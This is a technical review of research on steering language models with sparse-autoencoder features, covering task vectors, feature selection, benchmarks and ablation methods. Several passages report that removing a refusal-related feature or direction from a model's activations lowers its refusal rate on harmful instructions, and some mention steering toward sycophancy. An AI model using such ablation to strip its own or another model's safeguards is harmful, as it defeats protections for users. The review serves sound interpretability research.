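In *Extracting SAE task features for in-context learning*, Kharlapenko, neverix and colleagues (2024) found a more serious loss with task vectors, which are steering vectors for small tasks such as giving a word's opposite. Given a prompt like "hot → cold, big → small, fast →", a model infers the task from the examples. The task vector is the average activation at the arrows over many such prompts. Adding it at the arrow of a prompt with no examples makes the model do the task.

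In Phi-3 Mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters, task vectors lost much of their steering effect when reconstructed by an SAE. The vector for translating English to Spanish lost nearly all of its effect. The reconstruction included features related to the task, but also about 100 others, many of them active on most kinds of text. Steering with just one task feature worked almost as well as steering with the whole reconstruction. Gradient pursuit didn't help without modifications, because it selected the general features first, as they were the largest.

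Their solution was to keep the SAE's directions and fit the coefficients to the task. Starting from the roughly 100 coefficients that the encoder had produced, they adjusted them to minimise

loss on the task + λ · (sum of the coefficients' absolute values)

where the first term is the steered model's loss on prompts without examples. This left 8 to 15 features, many of them clearly about the task, and the new vector steered as well as the original or better. It also generalised better in the one case they report, where a vector made from single words had to translate whole sentences. The loss there was 18.1 with the original and 14.7 with the fitted version.

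Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, extended this to 23 tasks in Gemma 1 2B and repeated it in Phi-3 and two sizes of Gemma 2. They fitted the coefficients on 24 word pairs and tested them on another 24. The method removed 50% to 80% of the active features while preserving the vector's effect on the loss, and it nearly always beat gradient pursuit. Their main measure of performance relative to the original vector is

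(loss with the original vector − loss with the new one) / loss without steering

which is not the recovered effect, because it divides by the unsteered loss and not by the original vector's effect. Suppose that the unsteered loss is 10. If the original vector lowers it to 2 and the new one to 3, this measure is −0.1 and the recovered effect is 88%. If they lower it to 8 and 9, the measure is still −0.1, but the new vector has recovered only half of the effect. The losses of 50% to 80% of features are therefore impressive for vectors that work well to begin with and harder to interpret for weak ones.

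The bigger problem is that the fitting optimizes for task performance and never compares the result with the original vector. Fitted vectors worked even in early layers, where the original vectors had little effect. *Extracting SAE task features* itself rates the method's faithfulness to the original vector as low. The result therefore shows that a few of the SAE's directions can make the model perform the task, but not that those directions made the original vector work.

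Two observations suggest that the fitting doesn't just find an arbitrary combination that works. The fitting failed when the coefficients started from random values. And when the researchers added a fitted vector at layer 4, the activations at layer 18 shared 15 of their 25 strongest features with the ordinary layer 18 task vector. Some of those shared features are probably active on almost anything, so a comparison with an unrelated task would make the overlap more informative. *Extracting SAE task features* also proposes a stricter test, in which researchers choose interpretable features by hand and then fit only their coefficients. That test might well fail, because the fitted vectors still contained some of the general features, and removing them did significant harm.

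### Refusal with two dictionaries

For refusal, Kissane and colleagues compared two SAEs that differ only in their training text. Each was trained on 400 million tokens, one on web text and the other on chatbot conversations. On conversations, the two scored fairly close on the standard measures. The chat SAE explained 81% of the variance and recovered 96% of the loss, compared with 75% and 95% for the web SAE.

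The chat and web SAEs differed much more in rebuilding the mean difference for refusal (the refusal direction), where a single chat feature did better than 32 web features. This is probably because web pages often mention harmful things but seldom contain someone asking an assistant for help with them. The web SAE's closest feature is active on words such as "bomb" and "terrorists" wherever they occur, while the chat SAE's is active mainly at the end of a harmful request.

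The researchers then compared these two features with the full refusal direction by removing each from the model's activations and counting refusals on 100 harmful instructions. Removing the chat feature lowered the refusal rate more than removing the web feature, and slightly more than removing the full refusal direction. With 100 instructions, a rate near 50% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so the slight advantage over the full direction could be due to chance. The researchers checked some answers to make sure the model still wrote sensibly, but did not measure its general abilities.

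Removing a direction also tests only whether it is necessary for the behaviour, not whether it is sufficient. Kissane and colleagues compared the complete feature part with the original only by angle and squared error, so we don't know how much of the original's effect it recovers for either SAE.

In earlier work on Phi-3 Mini, a combination of features was needed to compete with the refusal direction. Two features were enough, and they did slightly better than the original direction on the same kind of removal test. Using more or fewer features generally gave worse results. The test used 100 prompts and a single automatic judge. The original direction was calculated indirectly and may have been a weak baseline.

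The same researchers had less success with sycophancy. A vector rebuilt from three features was less effective than the original at making Phi-3 agree with the user, although the model's output stayed more readable at high strengths. In two Gemma models, they found no small set of features that reproduced the effect at all. One of the three Phi-3 features seemed to respond to repeated phrases and another to multiple-choice answers, which suggests that much of the original vector represented the format of the questions.

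### The error part by itself

No published study appears to steer with the reconstruction error alone. The wedding experiment comes closest, since the gap between the original vector and its feature part at medium strengths must come from the missing error. But that gap shows the effect of removing the error, and because effects don't simply add up, we can't infer from it what the error would do alone.

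Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025) include reconstruction errors when they trace which model components contribute to a task. However, they estimate each component's effect from gradients and do not add the errors to the activations as a steering vector. These estimates were also rather inaccurate in the first six layers of Gemma 1 2B.

Few studies report, in any form, how much steering effect a reduced vector recovers. *Line of Sight*, with its 20-feature vectors for image classes, is one exception. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) reports keeping over 95% of a vector's steering effect after removing the part that most disturbed the model's attention. It doesn't use an SAE, and the part removed was only a small fraction of the vector's length, so most of the effect might have survived almost any cut of that size. Much of the recent work with SAEs uses their features to build steering vectors for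 particular tasks, which doesn't require explaining an existing vector. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) cites eight such studies.

A vector's length is a poor substitute for the missing measurements. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compared 50 behaviours and found no meaningful relationship between the size of the difference in activations and how well steering worked. Bhattarai and Alhanai's signal-to-noise ratio predicts steering success, but it depends on more than length. Both results concern whole vectors, and neither gives a reason to expect that an error part with 20% of the squared length has 20% of the effect.

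Kissane and colleagues' two SAEs would suit a direct test. If the web SAE lacks a proper feature for refusal, the missing direction should be in its error part, and adding that error part should make the model refuse harmless requests. Adding the chat SAE's error part should have a much weaker effect. If both error parts caused no more refusals than random vectors of the same length, the web SAE's poor reconstruction would matter less than it seems to.

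### Method, dictionary or behaviour

When a rebuilt vector fails to steer, the decomposition method may have assigned the wrong coefficients, the dictionary may lack the right directions, or the behaviour may not reduce to a few directions. Researchers have to change one of these factors while holding the others fixed to tell which is responsible, and they have rarely done so.

The evidence on the method comes mainly from task vectors. Mayne and colleagues blamed the loss of effect on direct encoding, partly because subtraction removes the offset that the encoder expects. But a task vector is an average of activations with nothing subtracted, so it keeps the offset. Kharlapenko and colleagues also tried encoding each activation before averaging, which avoids giving the encoder an unusual input. This worked about as well as averaging first, so the order evidently wasn't the main problem.

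Changing the coefficients restored the effect without adding any new directions. This suggests that the problem lay in the coefficients the encoder assigned, but the dictionary could still be missing a direction. Larger coefficients on overlapping features can compensate for a missing direction, as they did in the worked example's regression.

The case for attributing the problem to the SAE is stronger because Kissane and colleagues changed only its training data. They also trained an SAE on conversations using the base model, Qwen before its chat training. This SAE rebuilt the chat model's refusal direction better than the web SAE did, even though the web SAE had learned from the chat model's own activations. Because the two comparisons agree, luck with the random seed is a less likely explanation.

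The number of active features also matters. In Kharlapenko and colleagues' 2025 paper, fitted vectors needed a smaller fraction of their features when the SAE allowed more to be active. Google DeepMind's researchers found a similar effect in a one-layer model, where a dictionary trained with 99 active features gave better reconstructions than sparser ones, even when the researchers restricted it to a few active features. Training for extreme sparsity seems to leave some useful directions out of the dictionary.

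Results also differ between behaviours when the model, the SAE and the method are the same, as they did for antonyms and Spanish translation in Phi-3. One reason may be that some behaviours need more than one feature. In Gemma 1 2B, tasks that translate out of English share one feature for translating into a foreign language, but the model needs another to indicate which language, so no single feature can be sufficient. Where other behaviours need several features, the SAE may have split one concept into many. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that steering improves when a selection also includes features similar to those already chosen, as we would expect if the SAE had split concepts.

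The contrast between the anger and wedding vectors is harder to interpret. The anger vector came from two single words and the wedding vector from two sentences that differed in a negation, so the prompts alone could explain why one vector reduced to a single feature and the other didn't. Using the same SAE to decompose a wedding vector made from two single words would show whether the topic is the difficulty.

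## Steering with chosen features compared with steering with the full difference

Someone who only wants to control a model doesn't need to explain an existing steering vector. They can choose SAE features that look relevant, add those directions to the activations and judge the result by the model's answers. The mean difference is then a competing method rather than a vector to reconstruct, and a chosen feature can outperform it, as the anger feature did in GPT-2 XL. Researchers have compared the two methods far more often than they have tested reconstructed vectors. The results vary widely, mostly because researchers chose the features in different ways.

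### AxBench

SAEs performed poorly in an early large comparison, *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025). It tested steering methods on the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B and 9B, at two layers of each. For each layer, it took 500 concepts from the published descriptions of Gemma Scope features. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 answers that included it, and the Gemma model wrote 72 ordinary answers. The mean difference comes from these two sets. The SAE method needs no examples, because it adds the direction of the feature whose description supplied the concept.

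The steered model answered ten everyday instructions per concept. A language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it included the concept (c), how well it followed the instruction (i) and how fluent it was (f). The final score is the harmonic mean

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

which also runs from 0 to 2 but punishes any single failure. Marks of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, while a fluent, relevant answer that ignores the concept gets 0. Wu and colleagues chose the steering strength on half of the instructions and scored each method on the other half.

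Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, reprint these scores for Gemma 2 9B:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT (trained edits to activations) | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning with small added matrices) | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 (one trained direction) | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Mean difference | 0.322 | 0.158 |
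| SAE feature | 0.191 | 0.140 |

The mean difference beat the SAE feature at both layers, though only narrowly at layer 31, and asking the model for the concept beat every other method. ReFT-r1 also uses a single direction per concept, but trains it on the same 144 examples to both recognise the concept and help produce it. At layer 20 it scored about twice as high as the mean difference, so the mean difference is a fairly weak baseline.

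The examples also put the mean difference at a disadvantage. Different models wrote the answers with and without the concept, so the vector includes whatever distinguishes GPT-4o-mini's prose from Gemma's. It also includes differences between the instructions, because those for a programming concept were all about code, while those for the answers without the concept were a mixture of text, code and mathematics.

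The mean difference was among the best methods in the other half of the benchmark, which tested whether methods could recognise a concept in a text. Evidently, a direction can detect a concept well even when steering with it is a poor way to produce that concept.

### Features that detect and features that produce

Arad and colleagues argue that the same distinction explains the SAE's low scores. A feature's description is usually based on the texts that activate it, so the description shows what the feature responds to but not what amplifying it does.

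They measure the two separately. Both measures start from the 20 tokens that a feature's direction would promote most if it went straight to the model's output, which researchers call the logit lens. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that are on this list. For the output score, they amplify the feature while the model reads "In my experience," and check whether any token on the list becomes a likely next word:

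output score = P(steered) − P(unsteered), where P = (1 − r/|V|) · p

Here p is the probability of the highest-ranked listed token, r is that token's rank and |V| is the vocabulary size.

One feature at layer 8 is active on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 but an output score of almost zero. Steering with it at moderate strength had no useful effect. At high strength, the model wrote "school" over and over, as if the preceding word were "primary". A feature at layer 22 whose listed tokens are all forms of "hair" has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it produced a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

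In a random sample of 100 features from every layer of both models, input scores tended to be high in the first half of the layers and output scores in the last third. Few features scored high on both. A feature with a low input score can still be useful to the model. For example, a feature that is active on the word before "hair" and predicts "hair" would have an input score of zero, because it responds to one word and promotes another, as next-word prediction normally requires.

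Arad and colleagues then steered with each feature and counted how many of its 20 tokens appeared in the text. Keeping only features with output scores above 0.9 raised the average count from about 0.5 or 0.6 to between 1.1 and 1.4. Discarding the same number of features at random made no real difference to the count. The test is partly circular, because the output score and the count use the same 20 tokens.

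AxBench is a better test because a separate model judges the answers. SAE steering scored 0.546 at layer 20 and 0.470 at layer 31 when it used only features with an output score of at least 0.1. The mean difference had scored 0.322 and 0.158, so selecting features reverses the original ranking, which put the mean difference ahead of SAE steering. The selected features also beat ReFT-r1 at layer 31. Arad and colleagues report that the selected features reached 90.7% of the best method's score at layer 20, but this figure compares them with LoRA, which scored 0.602. ReFT-r1 scored higher, at 0.630, and the selected features reached 87% of that.

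Filtering the features explains only part of the improvement. Without any filter, SAE steering by Arad and colleagues already scored 0.293 at layer 20 and 0.387 at layer 31, well above the scores of Wu and colleagues. The filter accounts for about 70% of the improvement at layer 20 but only about 25% at layer 31. The smaller share at layer 31 fits the pattern across layers, because late features mostly have high output scores already, which leaves less for a filter to remove. The rest of the improvement must come from some other difference in how the two groups steered.

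The filter also makes the comparison uneven. AxBench pairs each concept with one feature, so rejecting a feature drops its concept from the SAE's average. The mean difference's published score covers all 500 concepts, including any that are hard for every method. Scoring both methods only on the concepts whose features pass the filter would be fairer.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, report that SAE features can come close to LoRA on AxBench when a supervised procedure selects and relabels them. They also found that very sparse SAEs may not be necessary for good steering. Their procedure requires labelled examples, so it loses one advantage of using SAEs. LoRA itself scored little more than half as much as a plain request in the prompt.

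### Aiming at a measured effect

The output score considers only the next word. Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024), in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, had already measured what steering does to whole passages. They added a vector at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, let the model write 896 short texts, and ran these back through the model and an SAE. The vector's effect is

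y = (average f(x) on steered texts) − (average f(x) on unsteered texts)

which has one entry for each of the SAE's 16,384 features. The SAE serves here as an instrument for reading the model's output, and the directions in its decoder need not be part of the steering vector at all.

Feature 12904 is active on months in dates such as "1st of January", but steering with it made the model write the digits of years. This is reasonable for a next-word predictor, since a year often follows a month. But someone who chose the feature by its description, to make the model talk about months, would have got years instead. Similarly, steering with a feature active on "say" increased the activation of one active on "hello". Many side effects were harder to interpret. For example, feature 12904 had its largest effect on a feature that is active on 45% of all tokens and has no clear meaning.

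To work backwards from a desired effect to a vector, Chalnev and colleagues measured the effects of 50,000 vectors and fitted a linear map

ŷ = xM + b

where x is the steering vector, M has one column per feature and b contains the effects that the map predicts whatever the vector. For a target feature j, the steering vector is

s = M_j / ‖M_j‖ − Mb / ‖Mb‖

The first term is the direction that the map predicts will raise feature j the most per unit length. The second is the direction that would best reproduce the common side effects, so subtracting it counters them. The formula does not require s to resemble feature j's own direction.

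Chalnev and colleagues compared the targeted vector with the mean difference and with the feature's own direction on nine goals, such as anger, weddings and London. GPT-4o-mini rated how well each text met the goal and how coherent it was, and the score is the product of the two ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1. At its best strength, the targeted vector scored highest on seven goals. The mean difference was best for French, and the feature's own direction was slightly ahead for praise. For London, the targeted vector scored 0.575, while the other two scored below 0.01 and produced no mention of London even at high strengths.

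In *Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions*, Soo, Chen and colleagues (2025) combined this method with the mean difference. They first encode the examples, then subtract the resulting coefficients. They discard features that are active on more than 1% of tokens and those that are strongest on the start-of-text marker. From the rest, they keep only the largest positive and negative coefficients and use the linear map to find a vector that should produce this pattern in the model's output. The calculation does not use the reconstruction error.

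These are the average scores over the nine goals:

| Study and model | Mean difference | One feature's direction | One targeted feature | Several targeted features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chalnev and colleagues, Gemma 2 2B | 0.123 | 0.128 | 0.368 | – |
| Soo and colleagues, Gemma 2 2B | 0.220 | 0.140 | 0.365 | 0.470 |
| Soo and colleagues, Gemma 2 9B | 0.273 | 0.227 | 0.347 | 0.398 |

Targeting several features worked best on eight of the nine goals in the smaller model, but on only four in the larger one. In the larger model, the mean difference worked best on anger, Christian evangelism and conspiracy theories. Soo and colleagues also searched for the best number of features to keep, a setting that the mean difference doesn't have.

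The studies in the first two rows use the same model, layer and scoring method. The two SAE methods they share scored about the same in both studies, but the mean difference scored almost twice as high in the second. For Christian evangelism, its score rose from 0.035 to 0.350, about the same as the targeted feature's. The most likely reason is that the studies used different example prompts. Much of the SAE methods' lead in the first study may therefore reflect a poor choice of examples for the mean difference.

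It is also hard to tell which step produced the gain in the second study. Unlike the mean difference, the new vector leaves out most of the features, and the linear map also gives each remaining feature a different direction. Decoding the same few coefficients in the ordinary way would separate the effects of these two changes, but none of the four methods in the comparison does this.

### Reweighting a mean difference

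A milder approach keeps the whole mean difference and changes its proportions. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, score each feature by

|average strength with the concept − average strength without it| / (sum of the two variances)

and select the k features with the highest scores. In every example they multiply the strengths of these features by a factor m between 10 and 100, decode the result and add back the reconstruction error. The mean difference of the altered activations is then

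v′ = v + (m − 1) Σⱼ (f̄₊ − f̄₋)ⱼ dⱼ

where the sum runs over the selected features and dⱼ is the direction of feature j. Everything in v is still there, including the error part, but it makes up a smaller share of the new vector.

In Llama 3.1 8B, the reweighted vector steered better than the ordinary mean difference for all six concepts tested. It raised the share of answers in the intended direction by 36 percentage points for political speech, compared with 20 for the ordinary vector, and by 24 for sycophancy, compared with 18. For the other four concepts, its advantage was between 2 and 6 points. Each test had 50 prompts, so the advantage was three prompts or fewer for five of the six concepts. Zhao and colleagues tried seven values of k and five of m. If they chose the best combination on the same prompts, that choice alone could produce gains of this size.

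A second experiment supports their explanation somewhat better. They amplified features outside the selected set, using vectors from a linear classifier, and steering generally got worse. In some cases it stayed about as good, perhaps because some unselected features were also relevant.

### How a vector with less in it can steer better

Removing parts of the mean difference can improve it as a steering vector, even though the full difference contains everything that separates the two averages. This happens because researchers choose the strength of each vector separately.

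Suppose a behaviour is proportional to x₁ + x₂ and the mean difference is (1, 2, 4). The SAE has a good feature for the first dimension and none for the second, and the third reflects only the topic of the prompts. Adding the whole vector raises the behaviour by 3. The filtered vector (1, 0, 0) raises it by 1, so its recovered effect is 33%. But if the filtered vector is scaled up to the original's length of about 4.6, it raises the behaviour by about 4.6, which is about 50% more than the original vector does.

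In a linear example like this, a vector's effect at a fixed length depends only on its cosine similarity to the direction that matters for the behaviour. Filtering removes a useful component but also a larger useless one, which raises the similarity from 0.46 to 0.71. The second dimension, which filtering removed, supplied two thirds of the original effect, so the filtered vector's stronger effect is not evidence that this dimension was unimportant.

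In a real model, damage to the text usually limits steering more than the vector's length does. Components of the vector that come from noise or from the topic of the prompts may add to this damage without contributing to the behaviour. Soo and colleagues removed the features tied to the start-of-text marker because these often introduced artefacts into the text and did little for the intended effect. When they tested the model's general knowledge at different steering strengths, scores for all four methods stayed close to normal up to a strength of about 50 and then declined in much the same way. At equal length, the vectors with chosen features didn't preserve general knowledge noticeably better than the mean difference, but they had more of the intended effect before the decline began.

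### Which features to choose

Measuring every feature's effect takes many runs of the model, so most researchers rank features by a statistic of their strengths and keep the top k. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* tests four such rankings in Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2 2B, including one based on the difference in average strength and one based on the difference in how often each feature is active. Steering success levelled off or fell as k rose from 100 to 1,500.

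The same experiments also tested steering with the full mean difference. The chosen features did better in 20 of 24 comparisons across four rankings, three tasks and two models. The widest gap was in steering the sentiment of Llama's text, where features chosen by one ranking succeeded 66% of the time and the mean difference 45%. The mean difference did better only in Gemma, on questions where the prompt contradicts what the model learned in training, where it beat all four rankings.

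Adding features that point in similar directions to the top features improved all 24 results, by about 1.4 percentage points on average and 4.5 at most. These gains were small, so the choice of ranking mattered more than adding similar features. A successful set can also include features whose labels seem unrelated to the behaviour. For reducing toxicity in Gemma, the five features with the largest differences included one for strong anger, one for vulgar sexual language, and one for medical test results and their implications.

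*Look Before You Steer* tests whether the strength a feature needs to steer can be predicted without running the model. For features that are more active on harmful prompts than on neutral text, it compares the smallest strength that raises the refusal rate by 10 percentage points with the feature's average cosine similarity to its 50 nearest neighbours in the dictionary. Features with more similar neighbours tended to need less strength. The rank correlation was −0.29 at layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, −0.55 at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and about −0.2 in Llama 3.1 8B.

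These correlations help rank features but barely predict the strength any one of them needs. In Qwen3 8B, there was no relationship among the features that responded to steering. Where the method works, it seems to do so because neighbouring directions overlap. In one test, the neighbours of easily steered features were 3.4 times as aligned with the average refusal-related direction as the neighbours of hard-to-steer features. This overlap could also cause unwanted effects, which the study leaves for later work.

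### Comparisons at equal disturbance

A method can look better just because its vector disturbs the model more. In the comparison of rankings, the chosen features gave less fluent text than the mean difference in all 16 cases where the study measured fluency. Fluency was mostly about 0.1 lower, on a measure where the unsteered models score about 4. Steering more strongly with the mean difference might have closed part of the gap in success.

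AxBench and the studies of targeted features deal with this by including fluency or coherence in the score. Another option is to fix the size of the change in the model's output and compare what each method achieves with it. Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026), in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, measure that change by the Kullback–Leibler divergence

D = Σ p(w) log( p(w) / q(w) )

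where p(w) and q(w) are the probabilities of the next word w before and after steering. D is zero if steering changes nothing. They adjusted every method's strength until D averaged 0.05 per token on separate texts, and then measured the change in sentiment and truthfulness.

Their own method trains the features at each layer to predict the features at the next one, so that the dictionary favours features that affect later layers. It beat all seven other kinds of sparse dictionary in 15 of 16 combinations of model and task. In Gemma 2 2B, it shifted the probability of positive sentiment by 0.213, compared with 0.161 for an ordinary SAE. The training method therefore affects how well a dictionary's features steer, even when the total change in output is the same.

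None of the eight methods adds a mean difference to the intact model, so the results don't settle whether chosen features steer better than the full difference. Kaneko and colleagues replace the activations at every layer with reconstructions and measure D from that starting point. In GPT-2 Large, the replacement alone moved the output by 0.083, more than the 0.05 allowed for steering. Steering with a mean difference doesn't require this replacement, so a fair comparison would have to count the replacement's effect on the output.

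Two vectors with the same D can also do different amounts of harm, because D includes the intended change. For one vector, all of the 0.05 might come from a shift towards more positive words, while for another, half might come from changes to unrelated words. Kaneko and colleagues acknowledge that matching D controls the size of the change but not how specific it is.

### What better control is evidence for

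When a chosen feature steers better than the mean difference, and random directions of the same length don't, its direction is causally effective, meaning that amplifying it changes what the model does. A description or a high activation can't establish this, as the "primary" feature shows. But it doesn't follow that the model uses that direction when it shows the behaviour without steering.

One reason for caution is that researchers choose steering vectors by their effect on the output, which doesn't show that the model normally uses those directions. Chalnev and colleagues looked for directions that make London appear in the text. The one they found may be how the model normally represents London, or it may produce the same words in another way, and the experiment would succeed in either case. Selecting features by output score has a similar bias, because it favours those that promote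 particular words almost directly. A feature that makes "I" or "Sorry" a likely first word could start a refusal without affecting how the model assesses whether a request is harmful.

Arad and colleagues calculate the output score by adding to the feature ten times the strength of the most active feature on the prompt. The model's later layers may react to such a strong activation in a way they never would to an ordinary one, which is another reason why an effect at that strength is weak evidence about normal operation.

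Steering can also work with so many features that success does not identify the mechanism behind a behaviour. In *Look Before You Steer*, all 300 features selected for Llama 3.1 8B raised refusals by at least 10 percentage points at some strength. Llama probably does not rely on all 300 for its ordinary refusals. Some probably act through neighbouring features, and others may disturb the model in a way that makes refusing more likely. The study has no control with unrelated features or random directions, so it does not show how unusual this ability is.

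The case that a model normally uses a feature to produce a behaviour would be stronger if the feature were active when the unsteered model shows the behaviour, and if adding the feature at about its natural strength were enough to increase the behaviour. The month feature in Gemma meets the first condition for predicting years, because it is active just where a year is likely to follow. Chalnev and colleagues' London vector may steer well, but it hasn't been tested this way.

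## Whether removing the named features removes the behaviour

Adding a feature can show that it is able to produce a behaviour, but not that the behaviour depends on it. To test for this dependence, researchers remove the feature from the activations and check whether the behaviour stops. There are several ways to remove a feature, and they can give very different results for the same one.

### Projection and feature removal

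Projection needs no SAE. If u is a direction of length one, the component of an activation x along it is uᵀx, and subtracting this component gives

x′ = x − (uᵀx)u

Projecting a direction u out of an activation removes the activation's entire component along u, whatever its source. If u is the direction of the mean difference v between two sets of prompts, projection also makes the sets' average activations identical, because they differed only by v. It therefore removes both the part of the steering vector that the autoencoder's features capture and the part left in its reconstruction error.

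Feature removal uses the strengths that the encoder computes. Setting some features to zero while keeping the reconstruction error gives

x′ = x − Σⱼ fⱼ(x) dⱼ

where the sum runs over the removed features and dⱼ is the direction of feature j. Discarding the error gives

x′ = x̂ − Σⱼ fⱼ(x) dⱼ

and the two results differ by exactly the error, x − x̂. Removing a feature is also not the same as projecting out its direction. If the feature is inactive, removing it changes nothing, but projection still subtracts whatever other features, the offset or the error contribute along that direction.

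In the earlier worked example, the behaviour was x₁ + 4x₃, the activation with the behaviour was (3, 0, 1), and the one without it was (1, 2, 0), which scores 1. Only feature 1 is active on the first activation, and the interventions give:

| Intervention on (3, 0, 1) | Result | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 0, 1) | 7 |
| Project out v | (1.44, 1.56, 0.22) | 2.3 |
| Remove feature 1, keep the error | (0, 0, 1) | 4 |
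| Remove feature 1, discard the error | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Remove no feature, discard the error | (3, 0, 0) | 3 |

In the fourth row, discarding the error accounts for 4 of the 7 points lost and removing feature 1 for only 3, so that row alone could wrongly suggest that the behaviour depends entirely on feature 1. Keeping the error avoids this confusion, but the behaviour can then persist through the error, because removing features cannot remove a component that the SAE never represented. Cui, Shen and Yang (2026) found in *SAE Interventions are Unreliable* that suppressing selected features may not eliminate a behaviour, and that what remained lay mainly in the reconstruction error.

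Projection has a different side effect. It moves both activations to the same point, so it also raises the score of the activation without the behaviour from 1 to 2.3. The model is therefore not in the state it would normally be in without the behaviour.

A third option is to discard the error from both sides of the comparison, by running the model on the reconstruction with and without the feature. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) do this to measure single features in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*. The comparison isolates the feature, but later layers may respond differently when the error is missing. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) keep the error in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, so that they start from the model's own activation.

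When Hoang and colleagues removed groups of features, they kept the error too. They used three kinds of SAE at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, each with about 65,000 features, and four tasks in which the prompt sets the rule. For each task, they selected features that were active on at least 90% of the prompts, removed them at the last token, and counted how many previously correct answers survived:

| Task | ReLU SAE | TopK SAE | Matryoshka SAE |
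|---|---|---|---|
| Copy a word from a repeated sequence | 95.7% (5 features) | 65.1% (5) | 64.3% (4) |
| Give the label for certain trigger words | 76.5% (25) | 18.4% (9) | 19.9% (14) |
| Apply a made-up rule | 71.3% (78) | 47.1% (22) | 17.9% (20) |
| Translate a word | 89.9% (27) | 72.9% (14) | 66.0% (16) |

Removing the same number of other features, matched for how often and how strongly they were active, left average accuracy between 92% and 99%. The selected features therefore matter, but how much depends heavily on the SAE. For the made-up rules, removing 78 features of one SAE did far less damage than removing 20 of another in the same model and layer. If certain features seem unnecessary, that may just be because the SAE spread the relevant information over other features or left it in its reconstruction error.

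### Reconstruction errors in circuits

Researchers can measure what the reconstruction error contributes instead of choosing between keeping and discarding it. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) do this in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, where they look for circuits, the parts of a model's computation that produce a particular behaviour. They represent the computation as a graph with a node for every feature at every token position. The graph also has a node for the reconstruction error at each position, so it still describes the whole model.

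Their main test was subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, a very small language model. The prompts come in pairs such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and the measure m is the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". The effect of a node a is

effect of a = m(first prompt, with a set to its value on the second) − m(first prompt)

Running the model separately for each node would take too long, so they estimate the effects from gradients and keep the nodes whose estimates exceed a threshold. To test the resulting circuit, they set every node outside it to its average value over the data and compute a faithfulness score of the same form as Cheng and colleagues' score. The score is 1 if the circuit performs as well as the whole model, and 0 if it performs no better than the model with every node set to its average.

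A feature circuit with fewer than 100 nodes recovered most of the model's performance, whereas a circuit made of neurons needed about 1,500 to recover half. But the small feature circuits include error nodes, each of which contains the entire error vector at its position and could hold many missing features. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison with neurons unfair, so they repeated the test without error nodes.

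Leaving out the residual-stream errors "severely disrupts the model", in the paper's words, and lowers the maximum faithfulness that a circuit of any size can reach. Leaving out only the errors of the attention and feed-forward blocks did less damage. The SAEs' errors made up only 1% to 15% of the variance, so errors that account for little variance can still be important to the model.

This loss is directly relevant to the error part of a steering vector. Setting an error node to its average value keeps the error the prompts share and removes what varies between them, including the change in error from singular to plural subjects. However, the removal affects every layer at once, so some of the damage probably builds up as each layer receives altered output from the one before. Removing the error at a single layer, where a researcher would add a steering vector, might do much less damage.

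In the reverse test, Marks and colleagues removed only a few features from the circuit and left all the errors in place, and the model could no longer do the task. So the errors were necessary for full performance but not sufficient for the task, at least in this model. The two results are compatible if the features carry the subject's grammatical number and the errors carry other information that later layers need to use it. Grammatical number is common in ordinary text, so an SAE is more likely to have good features for it than for refusal.

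Later circuit studies, including one by Kharlapenko and colleagues, have kept the error nodes. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) applies the same method to a classifier that predicts professions from biographies, and its diagrams mark the errors as causally relevant terms that the SAEs have not yet captured. Keeping the error nodes shows how much of a behaviour the features fail to explain, but an error node has no interpretation, so a circuit that relies on one only partly explains the behaviour. Marks and colleagues noticed that error nodes account for less of the total effect when the SAEs are better, and they suggest using this share to measure an SAE's quality.

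### Adding up separate effects

Even when the features are the right ones, measuring them one at a time can give the wrong total. With the desk lamp and ceiling light from the earlier example, switching off either one seems to have no effect, but switching off both makes the room dark. If g is the level of the behaviour when a given set of features stays in place, the interaction between features i and j is

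g(both) − g(i alone) − g(j alone) + g(neither)

For the two lights, counting a lit room as 1 and a dark one as 0, this quantity is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. When the quantity is zero, the combined effect of the two features is the sum of their separate effects.

Ma and colleagues measured how often effects add up in Gemma 3 4B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active features at one layer and removed 384 random combinations of them, leaving the rest of the activation unchanged. They then fitted a sum of individual effects to 256 of the combinations and tested it on the other 128:

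unexplained share = (mean squared error of the prediction) / (variance of g)

At the late layers used for the main comparison, the median unexplained share was 1.5% to 8.2% across six simple behaviours, such as verb agreement and recalling facts. Adding a term for each pair of features improved predictions for all 18 combinations of model and behaviour, but the sums had already ranked the combinations almost perfectly. Interactions were larger at earlier layers, where features have more layers left in which to interact. For a copying task in Mistral, the unexplained share was 18% at layer 8 and 2% at layer 24. Researchers often steer at early or middle layers.

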